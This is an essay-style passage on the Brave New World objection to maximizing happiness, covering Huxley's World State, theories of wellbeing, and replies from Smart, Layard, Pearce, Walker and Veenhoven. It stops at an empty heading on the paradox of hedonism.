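# Engineered contentment and the Brave New World objection to maximizing happiness

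## Huxley's World State and the argument against maximizing happiness

Engineered contentment is satisfaction produced by acting directly on a person's brain, beliefs or desires rather than by improving their circumstances. It might come from a mood drug, training in infancy, or a machine that feeds false experiences to the brain. The idea matters in political philosophy because utilitarianism seems to support it. Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of classical utilitarianism, wrote in 1789 that pleasure and pain alone determine what people ought to do, and later utilitarians have held that the right action is the one that produces the most wellbeing overall. If wellbeing is just happiness, a government should produce as much happiness as it can, and should apparently hand out any pill that would make everyone happy.

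Many people think that conclusion is plainly wrong, and they usually cite *Brave New World* (1932), a novel by the English writer Aldous Huxley about a world government that grows its subjects in bottles and keeps them content until they die. A happiness maximizer is any authority or agent whose only final goal is the largest possible total of happiness. The Brave New World objection is that a competent happiness maximizer would build a society like Huxley's, that nobody ought to build such a society, and that the largest total of happiness is therefore the wrong goal.

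### The World State

The story takes place mostly in London in the year A.F. 632, counted from the first Model T Ford. Ten World Controllers govern two billion people. Nobody has parents. Technicians fertilize eggs in a hatchery, grow the embryos in bottles on a slow conveyor for 267 days, and sort them into five castes. Alphas and Betas do the work that takes thought, and Gammas, Deltas and Epsilons do everything else. One lower-caste egg can yield up to ninety-six identical people. Technicians starve the lowest embryos of oxygen to stunt their brains, since their jobs do not require intelligence. They give embryos bound for the tropics a dose of hard X-rays whenever their tunnel turns cool, so that they emerge with a horror of cold. The hatchery's Director tells visiting students that the secret of happiness and virtue is "liking what you've got to do".

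Conditioning, meaning training or treatment that fixes what a person will like, fear and want, continues in the nursery. Nurses set eight-month-old Deltas down in front of picture books and roses, let them crawl close, then sound sirens and electrify the floor. After two hundred repetitions, the children will hate books and flowers for life. The state makes them hate books because reading might undo their conditioning, and flowers for an economic reason. People who love the countryside pay to travel there and then buy nothing, so the state teaches the lower castes to hate the country but love country sports that need a lot of equipment.

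The World State uses sleep-teaching for the finer parts of conditioning. Early experimenters failed to teach facts this way. One boy could recite a sentence about the Nile but still could not name the longest river in Africa. Sleep-teaching works for slogans because they need no understanding. Beta children hear how glad they are to be Betas a hundred and twenty times a night, three nights a week, for thirty months.

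Soma, the state's mood drug, relieves the unhappiness that conditioning fails to prevent. Workers collect four half-gramme tablets at the end of a shift and six on Saturdays. A small dose lifts a bad mood, and a larger one gives a "holiday" from reality. Nicol (2007), in *Brave New World at 75*, calls soma a dream drug without side effects. That is true of the ordinary ration, but not of the doses taken by Linda, a woman from London who has spent some twenty years stranded on a "savage reservation" in New Mexico. She comes home visibly old, which nobody in London has ever seen, and takes up to twenty grammes a day. Her doctor expects this to paralyse her breathing within a month or two, but he lets her continue because she has no work to do.

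Linda's son John grew up on the reservation with a volume of Shakespeare. After her death he throws a batch of soma out of a hospital window and is brought before Mustapha Mond, the Controller for Western Europe. He appears with Bernard Marx, an undersized and resentful Alpha, and Helmholtz Watson, a gifted slogan writer who has begun to want to write something better.

### What Mond gives up, and why

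Mond argues his case better than John expects. He has read the forbidden books and keeps a Bible in his safe. He agrees at once that *Othello* is better than the "feelies", films that the audience can smell and touch. But he says a society has to choose, because "you can't make tragedies without social instability", and people who get what they want, and never want what they can't get, would not understand the play. The World State also restricts science, permitting research only on immediate practical problems. Mond himself was once a good physicist. After he did some unauthorized research, his superiors let him choose between exile to an island and a future Controllership, and he chose the Controllership. On religion, he reads aloud from Cardinal Newman and the French philosopher Maine de Biran, who both thought that people turn to God as they lose their youth and prosperity. In the World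 State, people keep both until death. They once needed years of moral training to become patient and forgiving, and now they swallow two or three tablets.

John answers that he wants God, poetry, danger, freedom, goodness and sin. Mond replies that John is claiming the right to be unhappy, and John accepts the description. Mond then lists the miseries that come with it, including old age, syphilis, cancer, hunger, lice, typhoid and torture. John claims them all, and Mond shrugs. Bernard and Helmholtz go to islands, but Mond wants to continue the experiment with John and refuses to let him join them. John retreats to an abandoned lighthouse, where he whips himself for his sins. Reporters and sightseers find him there, and he hangs himself.

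John's answer is not a very good argument. One can want poetry without wanting typhoid, but Mond presents them as inseparable. Huxley came to see this as the most serious defect in the story. In a later foreword, he conceded that John can choose only between an insane life in utopia and a life in the village that is hardly less abnormal. The objection to maximizing happiness does not depend on the village, because it requires only that the reader think something is wrong with Mond's London.

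It is also doubtful that the World State is a happiness maximizer. Mond tells the students that stability is the ultimate need, for a reason that has little to do with how people feel: machines feed the population, discontented people cannot tend them, and half of humanity would starve if they stopped. Critics disagree about the rulers' motives. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction's *Huxley, Aldous* entry calls them self-serving, while Nicol thinks the state is at least ostensibly organized around what the governed want. Farrell (2023), in *Aldous Huxley and the Rebels against Happiness*, connects the regime with the "economist-ruler" of Huxley's essays, who serves industry and therefore wants as many people as possible with as few tastes as possible. Farrell also notes that Huxley thought eugenics and control by an elite might be necessary to save civilization, so the novel is not a straightforward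 attack on planning.

There is evidence on the other side. The state could cut lower-caste working hours to three or four a day, but it does not, because a trial of a four-hour day in Ireland led to unrest and heavier use of soma. Mond also suppresses a brilliant biology paper because he fears it would make the higher castes lose their faith in "happiness as the Sovereign Good", though he privately suspects they would be right to lose it. On balance, the Controllers seem to want stability first and to have found that happiness is the most reliable way to get it. The objection therefore concerns a government that Huxley did not quite describe, one with Mond's tools and happiness as its only goal.

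The theme predates Huxley's 1932 novel. In Yevgeny Zamyatin's *We*, published in English in 1924, the OneState governs its citizens, called Numbers, by supposedly mathematical laws. Huxley denied having read it, and Farrell traces much of the resemblance to H. G. Wells, whose cheerful utopia *Men Like Gods* (1923) Huxley had set out to parody.

### Theories of wellbeing

The people of the World State would certainly say they are well off. Whether they are right depends on what wellbeing is. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* entry, philosophers use the word for whatever is ultimately good for a person, rather than merely useful for getting something else.

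Hedonism is the theory that a life goes well for a person only to the extent that it contains more pleasure than pain. Bentham measured pleasures by their intensity and duration, and on that scale the feelies may well score higher than *Othello*. John Stuart Mill added quality, so that the pleasure of reading Shakespeare could outrank any amount of animal pleasure. Critics have long replied that if the extra value does not come from pleasantness, Mill's view is no longer hedonism.

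According to life satisfaction theories, wellbeing depends on how people rate their own lives as a whole, usually on a scale from 0 to 10. Social scientists often use this idea, but philosophers seldom discuss it. The Happier Lives Institute, a research organisation that studies wellbeing, argues that it is actually a desire theory, concerned with the desires people have about their lives overall.

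Desire theories hold that wellbeing consists in actually getting what one wants. Someone who wants to write a great novel and only hallucinates having written one has not satisfied that desire. Desire theories also have to settle which desires count. Derek Parfit, a British philosopher, imagined a drug that gives no pleasure but creates a strong desire for another dose every morning, and anyone who goes without it suffers. The supply is free and unlimited. If wellbeing is the sum of satisfied desires, people have a reason to become addicts. Desire theorists who want to avoid this result give priority to desires about how one's whole life goes, or ask what a person would want if fully informed.

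According to objective list theories, some things, such as knowledge and friendship, are good for people whether or not they want or enjoy them. On this view, an Epsilon too stunted to learn to read is missing something good, however cheerful he is.

A mental state theory is any theory on which wellbeing depends only on how a life feels from the inside. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *The Experience Machine* puts the idea this way: what does not affect our consciousness cannot be good or bad for us. Hedonism is the standard example. A life satisfaction theory also qualifies if only the person's rating of their life matters, since a rating is a state of mind. Ordinary desire theories don't qualify, because they require that people actually get what they want, but a variant that requires only the belief that they have got it does. Objective list theories don't qualify either.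 Mental state theories are the most exposed to Huxley's example, because if the World State can perfect how life feels, they leave no other grounds for finding fault with that life.

### The argument

Written out, the objection looks like this:

1. Government ought to produce as much happiness as possible.
2. Engineered contentment would produce more happiness than anything else government could do.
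3. So government ought to supply engineered contentment.
4. But government ought not to supply it.
5. So government ought not to aim at as much happiness as possible: premise 1 is false.

The argument is valid: anyone who accepts premise 4 has to give up premise 1 or premise 2. But rejecting premise 1 in particular also requires confidence that the technology would make people happy, and the novel gives some reason to doubt that. A population that conditioning had made fully content would hardly need a drug ration every evening. One of John's few happy moments comes at the lighthouse, when he is doing the slow, skilled work of carving a bow by hand and realizes he is singing.

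The argument depends mostly on premise 4, which is supported largely by a feeling. Bertrand Russell reviewed the novel under the title "We Don't Want to Be Happy". In a passage that Nicol quotes, Russell describes trying hard to believe that Huxley's world would be better than the real one, which he could think at moments but never feel. He suggested that "we do not value happiness as much as we sometimes think we do". But he offered this as only one of several sources of the revulsion, which is a problem for the argument because Huxley gave readers plenty of other things to be revolted by.

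The shocks given to infants hurt, so a happiness maximizer already has a reason to avoid them, and objecting to them is not yet an objection to contentment. The same is true of the oxygen-starved embryos, Linda's fatal dose, and the killings in the regime's early history, when, as Mond recalls, machine guns mowed down eight hundred "Simple Lifers" and gas killed two thousand culture fans at the British Museum. Exile is milder, and Mond even calls it a reward because the islands hold the most interesting people in the world. Still, a more capable state would produce no misfits, or would at least grant requests to leave like John's.

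The castes are harder to remove because Mond has an argument for them. The Controllers once settled Cyprus with twenty-two thousand Alphas and left them alone. Nobody wanted the low-grade work, everyone schemed for the better jobs, and within six years a civil war had killed nineteen thousand. Mond concludes that a stable society needs people made for drudgery, whether by nature or by the hatchery. But Huxley chose the experiment's result, and it fits poorly with the rest of the book. Mond's Inventions Office holds thousands of plans for labour-saving machinery, which he shelves because he thinks leisure makes workers restless. Engineers who can make a miner love heat could presumably make him enjoy leisure too.

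The strongest version of the objection therefore drops all of these features. In this version, contentment comes from a drug with no toxicity or a painless treatment in early childhood. Everyone has ordinary intelligence and equal standing, machines do the dull work, nobody faces punishment, and everyone is content for life. Only the trade that Mond described to John remains. Nobody writes anything like *Othello* or wants to, nobody pursues an inconvenient question, and nobody feels the loss. If this world still seems wrong, the objector has a case that happiness is not the only thing worth aiming at. If it now seems fine, the horror came from the features that were dropped, such as the treatment of babies. The revulsion is probably weaker here than it is for Huxley's London, but an honest objector should rest the argument on this weaker reaction.

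Philosophers and policy thinkers have five main responses available, and each gives up something different.

| Response | Premise 1: maximize happiness | Premise 2: engineering would do it | Premise 4: do not supply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supply a perfect happiness drug | Accepts | Accepts, if the drug is good enough | Rejects |
| A drugged society would not be the happiest | Accepts | Rejects | Accepts, for the sake of happiness |
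| Happiness should fit reality | Rejects: how people feel is not enough | Can accept for felt happiness | Accepts |
| Satisfaction must be the person's own | Rejects: the origin of the satisfaction matters | Can accept for felt satisfaction | Accepts |
| No authority should have the power | Rejects as a rule for governments | Can accept | Accepts |

Three of the five reject premise 1, but not all reject the same part of it. The premise claims both that happiness is what is good for people and that governments should maximize whatever is good for people. Someone who thinks that happiness must fit reality, or must be the person's own, disputes the first claim. Someone who would deny any authority the power to maximize happiness can dispute only the second. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a theory of wellbeing has no direct moral implications by itself. One can hold a very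 demanding view of the good life and still forbid the state to interfere with anyone's. One could also think that a lifetime on soma would be splendid and that no government should control the drug.

Some of the disagreement is also only about how to use the word "happiness." A philosopher who thinks happiness must fit the facts can keep premise 1 by applying the word only to happiness that does. In that sense, soma produces very little happiness, so premise 2 is false.

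### Drugs, conditioning and machines

So far "engineered contentment" has covered three different operations. Drugs alter mood. When Bernard's guests humiliate him by walking out of his party, he takes four tablets of soma and sleeps smiling, but his ambitions and his beliefs about the guests don't change, and he is miserable again the next morning. Conditioning alters desires. The Delta on the golf course is playing real golf and really likes it, but the state made him like it. Machines alter beliefs. The American philosopher Robert Nozick imagined an experience machine that gives a person any experiences they desire while their body floats in a tank. It doesn't change the person's ambitions but makes the person believe they have been fulfilled.

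The World State has no experience machine. The feelies come closest, but their audience knows it is in a cinema. Huxley's methods of producing contentment also overlap. Soma is mildly hallucinogenic, and in Linda's last weeks it blends the radio, the television and a dripping perfume tap into another world, an effect closer to Nozick's tank than to a tranquillizer. Sleep-teaching instils opinions about Epsilons as well as a taste for new clothes. The methods are still worth distinguishing, because a reply that works against one can fail against another.

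Desire theory easily explains what is wrong with the experience machine, since people who want to write a novel do not get to write one in a tank. It can also explain what is wrong with a drug that leaves people cheerful about ambitions they have not achieved. But it gives much weaker grounds for objecting to conditioning. Mond's boast that people get what they want, and never want what they can't get, comes close to a simple desire theorist's description of a perfect life. Asking what people would want if they were fully informed may not help either, because thorough enough conditioning would produce desires that no amount of information could change.

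If happiness must fit the facts, the experience machine is objectionable because its happiness rests on false beliefs, and so is soma at a deathbed. This objection is weaker against the Delta, whose golf is real. If the satisfaction must instead be the person's own, the Delta's is easy to fault, because someone else fixed his tastes before he could speak. The objection is harder to make against an adult who thinks about the machine for a year and then asks to enter it for reasons of her own. Practical worries also depend on the case. A drug carries risks of overdose and withdrawal, which a state that relied on painless early conditioning would avoid.

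## The view that a perfect happiness drug should be supplied

Some utilitarians reject premise 4. They think that if a drug would make everyone happier for life without harming anyone, a government ought to supply it.

The case for supplying the drug starts from the claim that happiness is the only experience that is self-evidently good. Richard Layard, a British labour economist and Labour peer, defends this claim in *The Greatest Happiness Principle* (2010). He notes that people can explain why health is good, since the sick feel pain and cannot function well, and why autonomy is good, since people feel better when they control their own lives. But they can give no further reason why happiness is good. If each person's happiness also counts equally, the common good is the happiness of all. This reasoning does not depend on where the happiness comes from. Layard and De Neve (2023), in *Wellbeing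 as the Goal for Society*, a chapter of the textbook *Wellbeing: Science and Policy*, write that a society should ultimately be judged by how happy its members are, "irrespective of how they became so". They are criticizing Mill's higher pleasures there, not defending drugs, but the principle covers drugs as well.

Doctors already prescribe chemicals that change mood, and few people think a patient's recovery from depression is worth less because it came from a tablet. In his 2003 lecture *Happiness*, Layard said that Prozac already helps many people to "feel themselves" rather than some sub-standard person they only half recognise, and he speculated that drug research would do the same for more and more people. He thinks drugs may uncover the real self, whereas the usual complaint is that they replace it. A defender of the perfect drug can then argue that if it is good to lift someone from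 misery to an ordinary mood, it is not obvious why lifting them from an ordinary mood to delight would be bad.

### Smart's electrode operator

The Australian philosopher J. J. C. Smart considers a more extreme case in *An Outline of a System of Utilitarian Ethics*, his half of *Utilitarianism: For and Against* (1973). He starts from an experiment in which the psychologists James Olds and Peter Milner put electrodes into the brains of rats. Some of the rats ignored food and pressed a lever every few seconds, for hours, to stimulate themselves. Smart imagines a bald man of the future with separate electrodes in his skull for the pleasures of sex, eating and drinking. The man works a few hours a week and spends the rest of his time using the electrodes. Smart asks whether all our ethical planning should lead to this, and answers "Surely not". He adds that people want to say men were made for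 higher things, even when they know that men evolved and were not made for anything.

Smart then removes the easiest objection, that electrodes might lead to less pleasure in the long run. Hedonists usually defend poetry against pushpin, a trivial game, by saying that poetry is more fecund, meaning that it leads to more pleasure later. Readers of poetry keep their interest for life and may become more sensitive to other people. Electrodes might do badly by this standard, since people might lose interest in everything else and die out. Smart therefore supposes that the operator does his full share of work, comes home to a few hours at the switch, and suffers no after-effects. The pleasure is so great and so easily repeated that it need not lead to anything else. Perhaps medicine and agriculture eventually advance so far that most people can spend most of their time this way. Smart says a pure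 hedonist would surely have to call that society satisfactory.

Smart is less sure whether the electrode operator is happy. The man is certainly contented and enjoying himself. Contentment, in Smart's sense, is roughly the absence of unsatisfied desires, a condition that even a stone meets. Enjoyment also requires satisfied desires, and the operator has those, because he is doing what he wants and would not rather be doing anything else. But Smart thinks that "happy" also expresses approval. To call someone happy, a speaker must be contented at the prospect of that person being in such a state, and at the prospect of being in it too. Most people do not want to become electrode operators, even if they know that they would be perfectly satisfied afterwards. People can also want something that they know they will regret. Smart once bought a cable-car ticket knowing that he would shortly wish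 he hadn't, and he would still have been annoyed if the seller had refused him one.

This explains why people hesitate over the operator, but it doesn't settle whether they are right to hesitate. If "happy" is partly a term of approval, two utilitarians could agree on every fact about the operator's life and still recommend opposite policies. Smart calls this an ultimate difference in attitude. He suspects that most of his readers, like Mill, have an intrinsic preference for complex pleasures, but he does not say that a pure hedonist who lacks it is mistaken. His analysis also gives no special authority to people who have not yet tried the electrodes. If everyone became an operator, everyone might approve of the life, and it would be happy by their standard.

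### Layard on soma and the experience machine

Layard discusses Huxley only briefly in his book *Happiness: Lessons from a New Science* (2005). He expects that if researchers invent a drug that makes people happy and does no harm, "most of us will sometimes use it". Prospect's review *Just don't call it paternalism* (2005) quotes this remark and accuses him of equivocating. The reviewer argues that a utilitarian has to show either that the unease about *Brave New World* is wrong or that the pursuit of happiness can accommodate it.

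The complaint is fair, because Layard predicts what people will do, while premise 4 is about what a government ought to do. The word "sometimes" is also hard to justify. If happiness is the only thing good in itself and the drug has no side effects, someone who takes it on Saturday and skips it on Sunday loses a day's extra happiness and gains nothing in return.

In their 2023 textbook, Layard and De Neve go a little further. They point out that most people in history have used alcohol or other substances to improve their mood, and that the problem has been the side effects. They conclude that it "may be hard to object" to a substance without any, but they don't say that a government should supply it. They respond separately to the worry about an interfering state. Research finds that freedom matters a great deal to wellbeing, so they expect a government that aims at wellbeing will usually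 offer people opportunities they can decline. This argument depends on people being less happy when they have less freedom. A perfect drug could make them just as happy, which would remove that reason for restraint.

Nozick's experience machine is another objection to Layard's view, since many people say they would refuse to enter it. In his 2010 article, Layard calls it "a flawed test" because people may refuse for reasons unrelated to valuing reality. They might doubt that any machine could deliver the same experience, worry that someone would switch it off, or want to make other people happy, which they could not do from inside.

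He and De Neve try reversing the choice. Suppose you are having a lovely time in the machine, and someone offers you real life instead, which would be solitary confinement in a rat-infested cell. Few people would leave. But this supports hedonism less than it seems to, because people can value reality without valuing it above everything else. Someone could stay in the machine to avoid the cell and still prefer an ordinary real life to a slightly more pleasant illusion. Choosing the illusion over that ordinary life would count against valuing reality, but the example doesn't test that choice.

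Layard departs from Bentham by giving extra weight to relieving misery, which affects how a government would distribute the drug. In his formula, social welfare is the sum of h^α/α over all citizens, where h is a person's happiness and α is a number no greater than 1. If α is 1, a given gain counts the same whoever receives it, as Bentham thought. If α is 0.5, raising someone from 1 to 2 counts about 2.4 times as much as raising someone from 8 to 9. A government following this rule would give the first batches of a perfect drug to its most miserable citizens. But further gains to happy people still count at any finite value of α, so if the drug were cheap enough, everyone would eventually get it.

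### Pearce and Walker on better drugs than soma

The British philosopher David Pearce is much less hesitant. In *The Hedonistic Imperative* (1995), an online manifesto, he defends using biotechnology to abolish suffering, partly on the basis of negative utilitarianism, the view that reducing suffering matters most. He calls this programme paradise engineering and thinks Huxley has given people a badly misleading picture of it.

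Pearce considers soma a poor drug. Philosophy Now's *The End of Suffering* notes in a discussion of Pearce that Huxley's citizens still have unpleasant feelings and take soma when they arise. Pearce wants to change the brain so that these feelings do not arise. He also objects to the quality of the happiness in Huxley's novel. In *Wirehead Hedonism*, he argues that the self-stimulating rat is the wrong model for engineered wellbeing, which need not be self-centred, or "insipid, empty and amoral" like life in the novel.

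Pearce instead proposes raising the hedonic set-point, the level to which a person's mood tends to return after good or bad news. On his website, HedWeb, he describes a very high set-point around which daily moods would still fluctuate, with clear, goal-directed thought and a deep love of other people. Suppose someone's moods now range from −5 to +5. Uniform bliss would hold them at, say, +15 whatever happened, while raising the whole range might give moods between +10 and +20. A failed project would still lower the person's mood, perhaps from 16 to 12, and a success would raise it again. Their worst day would be better than their best day now, but they could still tell from how they felt which things were going well. The rat at the lever can't tell this from how it feels, because each press feels good regardless of what else is happening.

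Pearce argues that this is possible by analogy with depression. Some people are depressed all their lives, so he asks why it should be impossible to be happy all one's life. The comparison has some force, because people with chronic depression often have better and worse days within a low range. But the fact that a person's mood can stay low for decades doesn't show that a brain would work well with an extremely high one. Pearce accepts that euphoria is often dysfunctional at present, and hopes that people will one day have the elation of mania without losing their sanity. On HedWeb, he speculates about bliss thousands or even millions of times more intense than anything available today, and treats present-day chemical mood-enrichers as a stopgap until then.

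The philosopher Mark Walker makes a more modest proposal in *Happy-People-Pills for All* (2013). He starts with people who are cheerful, energetic and sociable by temperament, whom psychologists call hyperthymic. This temperament seems to be partly inherited. In his 2003 lectures, Layard cited research in which the wellbeing of identical twins correlated above 0.4, while the correlation for non-identical twins was roughly zero, and it made little difference whether the twins had grown up together. Walker wants pills that would give other people the same advantage. People don't usually think that a naturally cheerful person's happiness is fake or that they ought to be gloomier, so it is hard to see why the same temperament would be worse if it came from a pill.

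Walker would let competent adults decide whether to take the pills. That makes his proposal easier to accept, but it means he is not defending a happiness maximizer, which would have a reason to press the pills on anyone they would make happier. Pearce's proposal has a similar difficulty. People prefer his fluctuating moods to uniform bliss partly because fluctuation preserves ambition and love. A strict hedonist can value these only for the pleasure they bring, and should choose a constant +25 for everyone if they would all feel better that way.

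### Explaining the unease away

Defenders of the perfect drug need to explain why so many people recoil from it. They can draw an explanation from another of Smart's thought experiments. He imagines a universe containing a single being, who falsely believes that others are in torment and takes great delight in it. Smart thinks this is better than a universe in which the being grieves over the imagined torment, because the sadist is happy and nobody else exists to be harmed. He admits that the thought is repugnant but suggests that the repugnance is a habit. Children who got an electric shock whenever they tasted cheese would come to find cheese disgusting, just as Huxley's Deltas come to hate roses. In the real world sadists almost always do harm, so people easily confuse a dislike of sadism's effects with a dislike of sadism itself.

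The same explanation may apply to soma. Every known powerful mood drug has harmful effects, such as hangovers, addiction or neglected children. A reader asked to imagine a drug with none of these may still react as if it had them. Huxley also presents soma alongside the cruelty of the hatchery and the nursery, and readers may prefer the life they are used to, a bias that researchers have tried to measure. On this account, the unease reflects real drugs and Huxley's skill as a novelist, and is very little evidence about whether a perfect drug would be bad.

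Smart's electrode operator is a fairly good test of this. Nobody has stunted his brain or forced him to take part, he gets his work done, and he suffers no after-effects. Smart was a utilitarian and had good reason to welcome the result, but his first reaction was "Surely not". One philosopher's reaction is limited evidence, but the cruelty in Huxley's novel can't easily explain it. Doubt about whether the technology works is harder to rule out as an explanation, because readers can accept a stipulation for the sake of argument without quite believing it.

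The operator and someone who takes Walker's pill both get their happiness by artificial means and, by stipulation, suffer no side effects. If the unease were mainly a learned distrust of artificial happiness, the two cases should seem about equally bad. But the pill seems much less troubling, probably because the person who takes it goes on working, making friends and caring how things turn out. This suggests that much of the unease is about what the operator has stopped doing. The debunking argument is therefore a better defense of Walker's pill than of the claim that happiness is all that matters.

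It also threatens the utilitarian position. Smart concedes that approval of the utilitarian principle may also be a product of moral conditioning, and that showing an attitude to be natural would not show it to be correct. Layard explains the desire for happiness by evolution, saying that humans survived because they enjoyed things that were good for survival. That would explain why people find happiness self-evidently good, whether or not it is the only good. In the blog post *Richard Layard's blue pill utopia*, Don Arthur asks what Layard can say to someone whose intuition is different. He quotes the writer Will Wilkinson, who says he would give up some happiness to keep his autonomy or accomplish something of great value.

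Hedonists can answer that the two beliefs have different sources. In *Analytic Hedonism and Observable Moral Facts*, the philosopher Sharon Hewitt Rawlette argues that people observe the goodness of pleasure directly, by feeling it. Nobody observes the wrongness of a contented society in that way. If she is right, tracing the unease about soma to habit could undermine that unease without casting doubt on the value of pleasure. But someone can be directly aware that pleasure is good without being aware that nothing else is, and Wilkinson denied only that happiness is the sole good.

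### Replacing people with something happier

Smart also noticed that if only total pleasure matters, it is not clear why the pleasure should belong to people. If a contented sheep is as good as a contented philosopher, he writes, the human population ought ideally to shrink through contraception while the sheep population grows by more than the same number. He suggests that perhaps just enough humans should remain to keep many millions of placid sheep safe from predators. Smart asks "Where shall we stop?" because the same reasoning seems to apply to fish and then to beetles.

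Later writers have extended the idea beyond animals to "hedonium", matter arranged to produce as much pleasure as possible from a given amount of material and energy. A strict maximizer with the right technology would turn everything it could reach into hedonium, including its own citizens. Soma would be wasteful by comparison, because people on soma still need food, housing and recreation. The maximizer would count its citizens' deaths as a loss only of the pleasure they would otherwise have had, and the hedonium would produce far more.

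Smart's main response to the idea of replacing humans with sheep is that it could not become a live issue, because nobody would have the slightest chance of getting it adopted. That may be true, but it doesn't address whether the replacement would be right in principle. His distinction between contentment and pleasure helps only a little. It excludes stones, which have no desires to satisfy, and it might exclude beetles. But Smart accepts that a dog may want to find rats as intensely as a philosopher wants to understand the universe, so a hedonist would still have to consider replacing philosophers with dogs.

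Layard and De Neve avoid much of the problem by changing what they add up. Their unit is the WELLBY, one point of life satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 for one person for one year. They aim for the most WELLBYs per person born and ignore a policy's effect on the number of births. Otherwise, they say, raising the birth rate would be one of the least expensive ways to increase welfare, and governments would choose it even if it made the average life worse. Under their rule, a billion extra sheep add nothing, and killing people counts as a loss. But the rule still permits changes in what the next generation is like. If technicians could produce the same number of people with simpler minds and perfect life satisfaction, which is close to what Huxley's hatchery does, the WELLBYs per person born would go up.

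Negative utilitarians such as Pearce can also resist the replacement because their priority is to prevent suffering. They have no urgent need to fill the universe with pleasure, since nobody suffers from the absence of hedonium. But Smart's brother, the philosopher Ninian Smart, pointed out in 1958 that negative utilitarianism would require a ruler who could destroy all life instantly and painlessly to do so, because this would prevent all future suffering. Pearce's programme would also end suffering, and it would leave people alive to enjoy the result, but a strict negative utilitarian has to prefer whichever method is more certain to work.

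The remaining option is to accept replacement and treat reluctance about it as a kind of prejudice. Discussing whether humans should give precedence to a superior species or a conscious machine, Smart compares people who value only their own species' happiness to members of a tribe who care only about the tribe. A hedonist could say the same of people who are reluctant to make way for hedonium. This position is consistent, but it undercuts the original case for the drug. Layard's examples were appealing because miserable patients got better and felt like themselves again. A maximizer who would replace those patients cares about the amount of pleasure and not about whether they are the ones who feel it.

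## The view that a drugged society would not be the happiest

Some defenders of the greatest happiness principle accept premise 1, that a government should make people as happy as it can, but reject premise 2 because they think drugs, conditioning and electrodes would do this badly. If they are right, a well-informed happiness maximizer would not build Mond's London, and disliking Mond's London is no reason to give up the goal of maximizing happiness.

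Samuel Brittan, a British economic journalist, makes this reply briefly in a commentary at the back of Johns and Ormerod's *Happiness, Economics and Public Policy* (2007). Brittan was hostile to happiness policy and put individual choice above anything a happiness meter might show. But in a postscript on *Brave New World* he admits that he can't use this argument against Huxley's state, which has conditioned its citizens not to miss a freedom they never had. He also sets aside the electric shocks, which he thinks the story doesn't need. He questions soma instead. He knows of no happiness drug that is free of bad side effects and after-effects and would let the world's work go on if everyone took it, and he doesn't expect one. "If there were a genuine soma," he writes, "I would have to rethink my attitudes," and he thinks most other people would have to as well.

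Brittan offers no evidence for his doubt. Happiness researchers have provided some by asking which kinds of life people are satisfied with, and pharmacologists and neurologists have provided more by finding out how drugs and electrodes affect mood.

### Pleasure and satisfaction with life

The Dutch sociologist Ruut Veenhoven built the World Database of Happiness, an archive of survey findings, and has used it to defend Bentham against Huxley. In *Greater Happiness for a Greater Number* (2010), he argues that soma gives people pleasure, which he doesn't count as happiness. He sorts satisfactions by whether they last and whether they concern one part of life or all of it. A pleasure is a passing satisfaction with a part of life, such as enjoying a glass of wine. Happiness is lasting satisfaction with one's life as a whole, and Veenhoven thinks governments should aim for it.

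He also predicts that Huxley's citizens would have little of it. In survey research, satisfied people tend to be active and to have close relationships, while materialistic people tend to be dissatisfied. Intense highs don't seem to help, since people who have more of them are, if anything, slightly less satisfied with their lives.

Comparisons between countries also support this view. Around 2006, average life satisfaction ranged from 3.2 out of 10 in Zimbabwe to 8.4 in Denmark. Across up to 146 nations, it correlated at +0.69 with affluence, +0.63 with economic freedom, +0.53 with political freedom and −0.69 with corruption. Together with measures such as schooling and tolerance of minorities, these factors account for about three quarters of the differences in life satisfaction between nations. Veenhoven concedes that a radical utilitarian would in theory have to permit mind control and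 repression if they made people happier. But he finds "no empirical evidence for any real value conflict", because the happiest countries are free and respect human rights.

The policies he favours are correspondingly mild. In 2007 he debated the historian Darrin McMahon, who had cited Huxley's warning about a nightmarish world in which everyone is happy. Veenhoven replied that Denmark was the happiest country on record and that this had not harmed the Danes. In a follow-up, *What Public Policy Can Add to Happiness* (2007), he suggested publishing how many happy years of life different old-age homes produce, and funding research on how choices such as when to retire affect people later, so that people could decide for themselves.

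These findings give a present-day government good reason not to imitate Mond, but they are much weaker evidence about what a government with soma could achieve, because no country in the database has it. In 1750 every fast ship had sails, and nobody could have learned from a survey of shipping what a steam engine could do. Even for existing countries, the correlations are hard to interpret, since the free ones are mostly rich and modern too, and Veenhoven says it is difficult to estimate the effect of each factor separately.

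Johns and Ormerod are more sceptical about the data. They point out that many surveys offer only three answers, such as "not happy", "fairly happy" and "very happy", so an improvement shows up only if it moves someone into a different category. Average happiness in the United States hardly changed over three decades in which incomes, inequality and life expectancy changed a great deal. Veenhoven disputes that happiness has generally stagnated, and reports gains of 0.5 points in Denmark and 0.7 in Italy between 1973 and 2008. Johns and Ormerod do trust studies that follow the same people over time, and these link happiness to stable families, good health and trust between neighbours. So the finding that relationships matter doesn't depend on the national averages.

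Veenhoven's distinction between pleasure and life satisfaction is also a weaker objection to soma than it first appears. He argues that people judge how satisfied they are mostly by how they have been feeling, rather than by comparing their lives with a standard. If he is right, a drug that kept someone's mood high for years should also raise their life satisfaction, which is what he wants governments to aim at. Huxley's soma wears off by morning, but a longer-acting drug is easy to imagine.

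Conditioning could raise happiness even more directly. In Veenhoven's account, the smaller component of happiness is contentment, the degree to which people think they have got what they want, whether or not they are right. A Beta raised on sleep-teaching would presumably rate her life highly. Veenhoven could reply that Mond's London fails to meet her universal human needs and that her mood would eventually show it, but the hatchery can alter those needs too.

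The principle Veenhoven defends may not be Bentham's. In a note to the 2010 paper, Veenhoven observes that Bentham applied his principle to animals, which suggests that Bentham wanted to maximize pleasant feeling. In *Happiness as a Priority in Public Policy* (2015), however, he says that Bentham seems to have had life satisfaction in mind. If the first reading is correct, a defender who answers Huxley by saying that soma produces "mere pleasure" has replaced Bentham's goal with another.

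Veenhoven's most interesting argument concerns the function of happiness. He thinks that good moods evolved as a signal that a person is meeting their needs and functioning well, which is why happy people tend to live longer and get on better with others. He uses this to explain why few people would enter Nozick's experience machine: they would have the signal without the functioning. The explanation is plausible, but it is awkward for someone who wants happiness to be the final goal. A driver wants the fuel gauge to read full because that normally means the tank is full, and has no use for a gauge that is stuck there. As long as happiness and functioning go together, a government can aim at either. Soma would produce happiness without functioning, and a government that then chose functioning would no longer be maximizing happiness.

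### The paradox of hedonism

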